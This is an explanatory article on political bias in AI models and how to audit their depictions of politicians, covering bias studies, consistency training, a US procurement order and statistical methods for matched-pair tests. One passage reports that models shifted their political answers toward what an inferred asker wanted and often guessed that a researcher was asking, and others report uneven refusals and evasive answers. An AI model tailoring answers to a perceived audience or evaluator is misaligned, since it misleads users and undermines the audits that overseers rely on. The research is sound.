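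Such a lean could affect voters. In an experiment by Potter and colleagues with 935 registered voters, those assigned to chat with a model had five exchanges with it about Biden's and Trump's policies. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. The researchers could not identify which feature of the conversations changed people's minds.

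### Whether newer models still lean

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies. The evidence on their successors is thinner and harder to interpret.

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot to judge 40 actions of recent US administrations. The models scored each action twice a day between 13 September and 12 October 2026, rating its long-term effect on the country from −5 to +5. The average score was +2.65 for Barack Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for those of Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second. Every model put the four administrations in the same order.

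Because the actions were not matched, this result does not prove a strong bias towards Democrats. Claude Opus 5 helped to choose the actions, and a fair-minded historian might also rate some far higher than others. Party cannot be the whole explanation, since the ratings for Trump's two terms differ by more than two points. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they probably learned from much of the same text.

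Vasilyev also cites a 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues, who questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. They found a small drift to the right and more hedging. The drift often coincided with new releases, which suggests that the companies' changes caused at least part of it.

Results can also change without a new release. For five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores, and the app showed little or no sign of the change.

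*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. It found that Grokipedia gave more prominence to alleged controversies in its entries on Keir Starmer, Britain's Labour prime minister, and Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman. But these were two examples, both of politicians on the left. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) covered 1,614 US politicians and found no evidence that Grokipedia favoured those Musk had supported.

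Grokipedia made liberals seem more liberal and conservatives more conservative than Wikipedia did, possibly because the model describes each politician in the language of their own supporters. A test that only measured which party came out better could miss this exaggeration because it runs in both directions. It could still mislead voters about a moderate senator of either party.

Some newer models may therefore lean less than those of 2024, but these studies do not settle the question for named politicians. The studies that controlled best for a politician's record tested older models, and the study of the newest models did not control for it.

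### Training a model to be consistent

In May 2026, researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, published a way to reduce the problem through training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) focuses on bias that is hard to see in any single answer. A model can write that a senator's speech contained controversial claims but was well received, or that it was well received but contained controversial claims. Both sentences are accurate, and the bias appears only if the model regularly uses the first for one party and the second for the other.

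The team started with Wikipedia's list of about a thousand controversial issues and kept roughly 500 that divide left from right in American and Western politics. They used these to write two sets of 500 training prompts:

- The first set asked how good or how bad something on one side was. The model lost points for refusing or hedging and gained them for a direct, thoughtful answer.
- The second set simply asked the model to describe a topic or a person, such as Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. For each prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The model earned most for an answer that a grader placed midway between them.

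In the second set, the researchers multiplied the score for balance by a score for helpfulness. A balanced and useful answer earned 12 points, a balanced but evasive one earned 4, and a useful but strongly slanted one earned 3. Adding the scores would have made it easier for the model to earn points with bland answers.

A research team trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its score on Anthropic's paired-prompt test rose from 82 to 98 percent, higher than the score of any leading model the team tested. The team also wrote 50 prompt pairs of its own and scored how similarly a model framed the two sides and how helpful its answers were.

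| Model | Anthropic's test | Similar framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The middle column suggests that models that pass Anthropic's test can still describe the two sides quite differently. The last column, which Phan and colleagues call "Helpfulness Consistency", shows how helpful the answers were on average, not how much helpfulness differed between the two sides. A model that hedged equally about everyone would score badly, so Claude's 64.3 percent does not show that it favours a party.

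Grok's 53 percent is far below the 96 percent that Grok 4 scored in Anthropic's test. Different settings, such as the system prompt, may explain much of the gap, because Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 got nearly the same scores on the team's 50 pairs.

When the team gave Claude Opus 4.7 a system prompt with Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its framing score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent. The instructions apparently made Claude more balanced by making it more cautious. The training improved both scores for Qwen.

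Newer models did not reliably do better on the 50 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 64.7 percent across the two scores, GPT-5.2 averaged 43.0 percent and GPT-5.5 averaged 57.2 percent.

A model's political preferences were also a poor predictor of how evenly it helped people. The researchers asked models to choose between policy proposals and placed the models on a scale with simulated US politicians, on which Biden scored −9.4 and Trump +9.7. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0, yet the two did equally well on Anthropic's test. Grok 4.3 scored +3.0, closer to the centre than either, but did worst.

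Only four of the 50 pairs match individual elected politicians: Obama with Ronald Reagan, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with Marjorie Taylor Greene, Elizabeth Warren with Ted Cruz, and Bernie Sanders with Trump. The rest cover subjects such as gun control, newspapers and veganism. The published scores combine all 50 pairs, so they are little help in judging how models treat politicians in particular. In a separate test of how much a model values different people's lives, training narrowed the gaps least for public figures, because a few polarising ones still received low values.

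The method also assumes that the right answer lies halfway between two slanted ones. That is reasonable for a contested policy but less so for a politician's record, because the midpoint between a hostile biography and a flattering one may be inaccurate. As the paper acknowledges, the trained model would learn the wrong midpoint if Gemini's left-wing and right-wing examples were not equally slanted.

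### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and that are politically neutral. The neutrality requirement bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma.

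In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should apply the order. Agency contracts must require suppliers to follow the two principles. Suppliers must provide documents such as a summary of the model and its acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. The guidance discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical details such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a score that models must reach.

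Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness results while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of promoting it. Anthropic had been reporting on political bias since February 2025, before the order, so the pressure may better explain when it announced the results than why it did the work.

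The main objection to the order is that it lets a government define neutrality. The administration cited an idea associated with its opponents as an example of dogma and gave no example from its own side. A later Democratic president could keep the wording and change the example. The problem is worse for depictions of officials, because the president is among the people depicted. If a model wrote harsher jokes about Trump than about Obama, the official deciding whether this broke a contract would work for Trump.

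Supporters can reply that every customer may decide what to buy, and that a government should not pay for a tool that is biased against half of its citizens. The order does not apply to models that the public uses, and companies can satisfy much of it by disclosing how their models work. But a company usually builds its government and public products on the same model, so a condition in a federal contract can affect the public products too.

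The word "deliberately" also limits what the order can achieve. If models lean left mainly because of the text they learned from, or as a side effect of later training, no developer has deliberately built in a judgment. The order could then miss most of the bias researchers have measured, but it would be easy to apply to an openly stated company policy that the administration disliked.

Agencies could ask suppliers to publish paired results that show how often each party got the better answer. The agencies would then not have to define neutrality themselves, and voters, journalists and both parties could argue about the same figures. For claims about politicians, the figures would have to come from matched requests about named people, which the companies' main tests do not include.

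## How to test depictions of politicians for even-handedness

An auditor can test how a model depicts politicians by extending Anthropic's paired prompts from issues to named people. The auditor asks for the same joke, picture or speech about comparable members of each party, then counts how often the answers differ and which party they favour.

### Choosing the politicians

Each politician needs a counterpart from the other party who holds the same kind of office, is about as famous, is of the same sex and has served for a similar time. A difference in any of these can change an answer for reasons unrelated to party. For example, image systems draw famous faces better, and the 2024 study of British MPs found that some models protected women more than men.

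Fame is the hardest of these to match. Elbouanani and colleagues estimated it by counting how often news articles mentioned each politician. An auditor could do the same with articles from the past year and pair people with similar counts. Some famous pairs work for text but not for images. Phan and colleagues reasonably matched Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan for text, but Reagan is dead, so a difference in an image test might only mean that the company has separate rules for depicting dead people.

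An audit needs to include many politicians, because a few names, however carefully matched, are not enough to show why a model refuses a request. NewsGuard asked three image generators for pictures of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with five world leaders, according to AFP's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (2026). Grok made all five, ChatGPT made none, and Gemini refused only the picture with Donald Trump. That refusal may have been due to his party, his position as sitting US president, or news coverage of his links to Epstein, and five names are too few to tell which.

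### Writing requests that fit either person

A request has to make equal sense for both politicians in a pair. "The senator asleep during a budget debate" works for any senator, while "the senator who blocked the border bill" is true of only some. Elbouanani and colleagues dropped sentences that became false or ungrammatical when they changed the name, and wrote a male and a female version of each sentence they kept.

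The test should include both flattering scenes, such as a senator pulling a child from a river, and mocking ones. Refusing jokes about a party helps it and refusing praise hurts it, so the two effects could cancel out if the auditor added them together. The test should leave out sexual images, because a system that failed would produce the abuse that the rule exists to prevent.

Test requests also go out of date, so Greene and colleagues suggest drawing them from a rolling sample of headlines, dropping the oldest and keeping the mix of topics stable.

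Auditors can use invented private people as a baseline. For each politician, Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 make up a name that suited someone of the same sex, birth year and country. Auditors can do the same, but should check that the name does not belong to someone easy to find. For an image test, they also need to upload an AI-made portrait of the invented person, and they should upload the politician's portrait too, since many companies have stricter rules for uploads than for names.

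### Repeating requests and varying the person who asks

Models give different answers to the same request, so a single attempt is weak evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes a study of three generators that used 8,700 pictures of politicians, and warns that auditors need very large samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends sampling each answer repeatedly and comparing results question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that these two steps together can reveal differences several times smaller than a simple comparison of averages can.

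It is better for an auditor to make five attempts per prompt, record how many succeed, and count the request as fulfilled if at least three do, than to count a single success as enough. Urman and colleagues made up to 25 attempts per prompt with DALL·E 3 and recorded a refusal only if all of them failed. That suited their purpose of collecting pictures, but it would hide most unequal treatment. A system that refused 60 percent of attempts for one party and 10 percent for the other would almost certainly produce a picture for both within 25 tries.

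The auditor should submit both prompts in a pair within minutes of each other, because companies can change their filters without notice. They should also test the product people use, since a chatbot may rewrite a prompt before the image model receives it.

Models also respond to clues about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. With no information about the asker, the models gave answers closer to Democrats' views on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

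The researchers also asked the models to describe the person behind the unlabelled questions. In 94 percent of replies, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Ordinary requests for jokes and pictures should make an audit less obvious. The study measured opinions on issues, so nobody knows whether jokes about politicians shift as much depending on who asks. An auditor can find out by sending each pair three times: with no information about the asker, from a supporter of party A and from a supporter of party B.

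### Grading without knowing the party

| Measure | What to record | What a cruder test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Full answer, answer after a disclaimer, milder substitute or refusal | A tame joke offered in place of the one requested |
| Realism | How many viewers take the picture for a photograph | A cartoon for one party and a realistic fake for the other |
| Harshness | A score from 1 to 5, with the name hidden | Mild teasing for one party and cruelty for the other |
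| Added caveats | The number and content of warnings and counterarguments | Apologies attached to jokes about only one party |
| Likeness | Whether people who know the politician recognise the face | A stranger drawn in the politician's place |

Many bias studies discard refusals before grading. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this using prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. In one set, Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans but only 20 of 60 about Americans. None of the seven grading tools they tried identified this gap. When the researchers left the refusals in, several tools rated them harmless, which made the treatment of North Koreans look less biased.

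Even counting refusals takes care. In a second set of prompts, the researchers' software at first missed 20 refusals because the model had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Including them raised the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.15 to 1.76. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from content and putting answers that begin with a disclaimer in their own category.

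A model can also be uneven in how it refuses. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models for jokes and swapped the identities of the teller and the target. GPT-4o flatly refused 63 percent of requests for a white person's joke about a Black person. When the roles were reversed, it flatly refused 25 percent and offered a substitute joke in 48 percent. A yes-or-no count would treat the flat refusals and the substitutes alike.

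For text, the grader should see "Politician X" instead of the name. For pictures, raters can judge harshness with the face covered, then uncover it to judge likeness. Software can do some of this work, but in *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), GPT-4o made errors in about 11.5 percent of cases when identifying leading candidates in Instagram stories. It would probably do worse with town councillors, so people who know them should check those pictures.

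The choice of human graders also matters. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies tested, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. Agreement across party lines is stronger evidence than either group's view alone. Hall's essay on the research, *AI's Political Architecture*, reports that in a later round Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of five major models. Hall also found that models' ratings of bias often differ from the public's, and he argues that companies should not grade themselves.

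An audit of jokes could use a panel with equal numbers of supporters from each party. The panel would rate every joke with the politician's name hidden, then again with it shown. The first rating measures the joke itself, and the second shows how each party's supporters would experience it.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor sends a model 200 pairs of satirical requests. Each pair has one request about a politician from party A and one about a matched politician from party B.

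| | Fulfilled for B | Refused for B |
|---|---|---|
| **Fulfilled for A** | 150 | 24 |
| **Refused for A** | 10 | 16 |

The model fulfils 174 requests to mock party A (87 percent) and 160 to mock party B (80 percent), a gap of 7 percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the 166 pairs in which both requests had the same outcome. If party made no difference, the other 34 should split about evenly, 17 to 17. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

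(24 − 10)² / (24 + 10) = 196 / 34 ≈ 5.76

This gives a p-value of about 0.016. If party made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1.6 percent of such tests. The test has several versions for small samples. The exact version gives 0.024 here, and the mid-p version gives 0.017. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares them and recommends the mid-p and ordinary versions, because the exact one is too cautious.

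The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 13 points, so the test suggests that the model favours party B, but the difference could be trivial or large.

### Why ten requests about one senator are not ten separate tests

This calculation assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. Suppose they come from 20 matched pairs of politicians, with ten requests about each person. If the system blocks the name of one senator from party B, all ten requests about her fail, and one decision is counted as ten pieces of evidence. Without her and the politician matched with her, the split might be 14 to 10, a gap of about 2 points with a p-value of 0.41.

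Medical researchers have faced the same problem. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared people's answers with those their relatives gave for them, and each pair answered several questions. It used an adjusted McNemar test developed by Durkalski and colleagues. Applied to politicians, the method first calculates a gap *d* for each matched pair: the number of requests fulfilled only for A, minus the number fulfilled only for B, divided by the number of requests. The test statistic is then

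(sum of all *d*)² / (sum of all *d*²)

The blocked senator's pair has a *d* of 1. Suppose eleven of the other 19 pairs have a *d* of 0.1, seven have −0.1 and one has zero. The statistic is 1.4² / 1.18 ≈ 1.66, and the p-value rises from 0.016 to about 0.20. The overall gap is still 7 points, but it is no longer good evidence of a difference between parties. Blocking the senator's name may still be unfair and deserves a separate mention in the results.

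Resampling pairs of politicians leads to the same conclusion. A computer draws 20 pairs at random from the original 20, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all ten requests for each pair it draws, calculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results runs from about −1 to 19 points, which is much wider than before and includes zero.

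Ignoring this kind of grouping is a common mistake. A standard error measures how far a result is likely to be off by chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, cites research in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. Paraphrases of one question are not independent either, so ten wordings of the sleeping joke do not count as ten separate tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions.

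### How many politicians a test needs

An auditor has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap, at the usual 5 percent significance level, if the true gap is about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. Detecting a 7-point gap therefore requires a standard error of 2.5 points. Suppose that, with ten requests about each person, the measured gap varies across pairs of politicians with a standard deviation of 20 points. The auditor then needs (20 / 2.5)² = 64 pairs, or 128 politicians.

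Sending more requests about each politician reduces the number of pairs needed, but only to a limit. If 15 of those 20 points reflect lasting differences between pairs, 40 requests about each politician would lower the number to 43, and no number of requests would bring it below 36. The first design uses 1,280 requests and the second 3,440, so adding politicians takes fewer requests than adding jokes about each one. The US Senate has only 100 members, so the first design also needs governors, members of the House or mayors.

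A small test that finds no significant gap proves little, and a company could pass by testing too few people. *A Calibrated Instrument* avoids this by setting limits in advance and checking whether the result falls within them. An auditor might call a model even-handed only if the data rule out a gap of more than 5 points in either direction. With the same spread between politicians, that would take almost 140 pairs even if the model were perfectly fair.

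The same paper tests its method by comparing a model with itself, which should show no difference. An auditor of political depictions could likewise match Democrats with other Democrats. If many more than one in twenty such tests show a significant gap, the matching or the arithmetic is faulty.

### Is the gap between officials and private people equal?

Courts give officials less protection from ridicule than they give private people, so a model that follows their reasoning should mock a senator more readily than a neighbour. That difference should not depend on the senator's party.

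To check this, the auditor has to give the invented private people a party as well, for example by describing one as a baker who campaigns for party A. Without party labels, both parties' officials would share the same baseline. Subtracting it from each would simply give the original 7-point gap again. These numbers, also invented, show how much the labels matter:

| Satirical requests fulfilled | Party A | Party B | Difference |
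|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 87% | 80% | 7 points |
| Private supporters, model 1 | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| Gap between officials and private people, model 1 | 30 points | 30 points | 0 |
| Private supporters, model 2 | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| Gap between officials and private people, model 2 | 35 points | 28 points | 7 points |

Model 1 is more cautious about depicting anyone connected with party B, whether or not they hold office. Model 2 treats the two parties' private supporters alike but is more cautious about depicting party B's officials. Model 1's developer should reduce the model's general caution about party B, while model 2's developer should look for a problem in how the model handles officials' names or applies its rules on satire.

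A model can have an equal gap and still be unfair, as with model 1, so the auditor should publish all four rates. The comparison is also noisier than the simple one because it uses four rates instead of two. If all four rates vary equally, it needs about twice as many matched sets of people to be as precise.

How much more often a model should agree to depict officials than private people depends on the request. The gap should be large for cartoons about work, but the model should almost never produce a realistic arrest photo of either group. Models already take some account of a different kind of status. On average, four of the models that Kim and colleagues tested refused 52 percent of requests for a software engineer's joke about a janitor and 22 percent of requests for a janitor's joke about a software engineer. This resembles the common view that comedians should mock people with more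 power than themselves, but a janitor who sits on the town council should still expect jokes about her votes.

### What a 95 percent score can hide

A score of 95 percent on Anthropic's test leaves about 68 unequal pairs. If 50 of these favour party A and 18 favour party B, McNemar's formula gives (50 − 18)² / 68 ≈ 15.1. A value this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tests, assuming the pairs are independent. The model clearly leans towards party A despite its high score.

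Another model might score 90 percent, with its 135 unequal pairs split 68 to 67. It is less consistent but has no measurable lean. A ranking by score alone would put the first model ahead.

The first model's overall lean is small, at 32 pairs out of 1,350, or 2.4 percentage points, but it matters more if it is concentrated in one type of task. Each type has 150 pairs, so if all 50 pairs that favour party A were jokes, the model would favour that party in a third of its political humour, which users would notice. Companies should therefore publish the direction of the failures for each type of task, along with the total.

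### What counts as fair

Fairness could mean that a model applies the same rules to both parties, refuses both parties' requests equally often, or writes about both in the same tone. These standards can conflict.

Applying the same rules to both sides can produce unequal refusal rates, as with the midterm ads. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) classified 9.2 percent of the images shared by right-leaning accounts as deepfakes, against 3.9 percent for left-leaning ones. If requests to an image generator followed the same pattern and every deepfake broke the generator's rules, a perfect filter would refuse 92 of every 1,000 requests from the right and 39 of every 1,000 from the left. To equalise the rates, the company would have to let through 53 prohibited fakes from the right or refuse 53 legitimate requests from the left.

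Matched requests avoid this problem because the auditor sends the same requests about politicians from both parties. They measure whether a model applies its rules equally, which is the best of the three standards for refusals. Refusal rates in ordinary use are still worth publishing, since a large difference between the parties is a reason to re-examine the rules.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can be completely neutral, because the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position and staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. They also argue that no one can fully verify neutrality, since a developer's intentions are hidden and the consequences of an answer are uncertain. They still think approximations are worthwhile and propose eight, some for single answers, some for a whole system and one for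 all the systems that people can choose from.

"Uniform neutrality" is the approximation closest to a matched test. Fisher and colleagues write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that model M should respond similarly to request x whether the details are K or L. For example, it should express similar sentiments about Trump and Obama. A model can meet this standard while being rude about politicians, as long as it is equally rude about both parties. A model that refuses every request also meets it, so an auditor has to report helpfulness separately.

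They contrast this with "reflective neutrality", in which a system mirrors each user's own leaning. A model that mocked party A for party B's supporters, and party B for party A's, would meet that standard. Such mirroring is harmless if users choose the target, but not if the model refuses to write a joke because it has guessed how the user votes. Sending requests from supporters of both parties would reveal such refusals.

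### When politicians behave differently

Requiring an equal tone can make a model less accurate when politicians' records differ. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting two sides as equal can make a weak claim look credible. In an extreme case Hall describes from February 2024, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it left the answer up to the individual.

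Invented scenarios make even-handedness easier to test. A senator's record doesn't determine how funny it would be if she fell asleep in a budget debate, so a model has little reason to write a crueller version for one party. For biographies, the auditor can pair politicians who missed a similar share of votes or were convicted of similar offences. The model can be critical, provided it is equally critical of both.

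Neither method removes the problem entirely. A joke about sleeping is sharper if its target has dozed off on camera, and the model's training data may include reports of that. Matching records requires someone to decide which scandals are equivalent, and people from different parties will disagree. The auditor can have a panel from both parties choose the matches before anyone sees the model's answers, then check whether the result holds without the most disputed pairs.

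Comparing each politician with an invented person of the same sex and age also helps. If the model treats two politicians differently when asked for a joke about them sleeping, but treats their invented counterparts alike, it is drawing on something it associates with those politicians. That may be their conduct, slanted press coverage or their party, and this test alone can't show which.

### Countries with more than two parties

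A single left-right comparison would miss a lot in a country like Sweden, which has eight parties in parliament. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared models' answers with the positions of all eight before the 2026 election. It counted refusals separately and found 1,301 among 146,350 answers, with rates ranging from 0.1 percent for Mistral to 2.9 percent for DeepSeek. When refusals are this rare, an auditor may learn more from differences in tone.

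The important difference may also be between mainstream and radical parties. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models translated European Parliament speeches by the traditional left and right better than those by the radical left and far right. The models also translated the Greens' speeches poorly, so distance from the centre does not fully explain the differences in translation quality.

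With eight parties, the auditor matches sets of eight politicians, perhaps ordinary members of parliament, since small parties seldom supply prime ministers. Comparing every party with every other would take 28 tests. If these were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 76 percent. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, which compared five models on the same 100 orthodontic questions, used a procedure that limits this risk. It first tested for any difference among the models with Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test to more than two groups, then compared pairs of models using Holm's adjustment, which sets a stricter standard for each test. With 28 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 28, or about 0.0018, the next below 0.05 / 27, and so on. An auditor should still resample by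 matched set, because Cochran's Q also assumes independent requests.

Testing one leader is not enough to show how a model treats a party. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) tested associations with American and Indian parties and leaders, and found balanced sentiment towards India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. But more than 70 percent of the associations with Atal Bihari Vajpayee, an earlier prime minister from the same party, were positive.

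### Incumbents and challengers

The same method can compare an incumbent with the challenger in the same race. They hold different offices by definition, so the auditor cannot match them on that. If most incumbents in the sample come from one party, a preference for incumbents will also look like a preference for that party. The solution is to include equal numbers of races with incumbents from each party. In these invented results, the figures are the percentages of flattering requests that the model fulfilled:

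| | Party A's candidate | Party B's candidate | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races with an incumbent from party A | 84% | 76% | 8 points |
| Races with an incumbent from party B | 80% | 82% | −2 points |

The average of the two gaps, 3 points, is the advantage of belonging to party A. Half the difference between them, 5 points, is the advantage of being the incumbent. An auditor who looked only at the first row would report an 8-point bias towards party A, though 5 of those points come from incumbency.

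Some of that 5-point advantage may arise because the model has more information about incumbents. To check, the auditor can supply a portrait and a short biography of each candidate and see whether the advantage shrinks. If it does, the developer can fix much of the problem by letting the model look up current candidates.

Refusing challengers and incumbents at the same rate may still affect them unequally. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) detected AI in 7.6 percent of the text samples and 6.1 percent of the images it collected from US campaigns, and found more on average from challengers than from incumbents. Equal refusal rates are therefore likely to disrupt more of the challengers' work.
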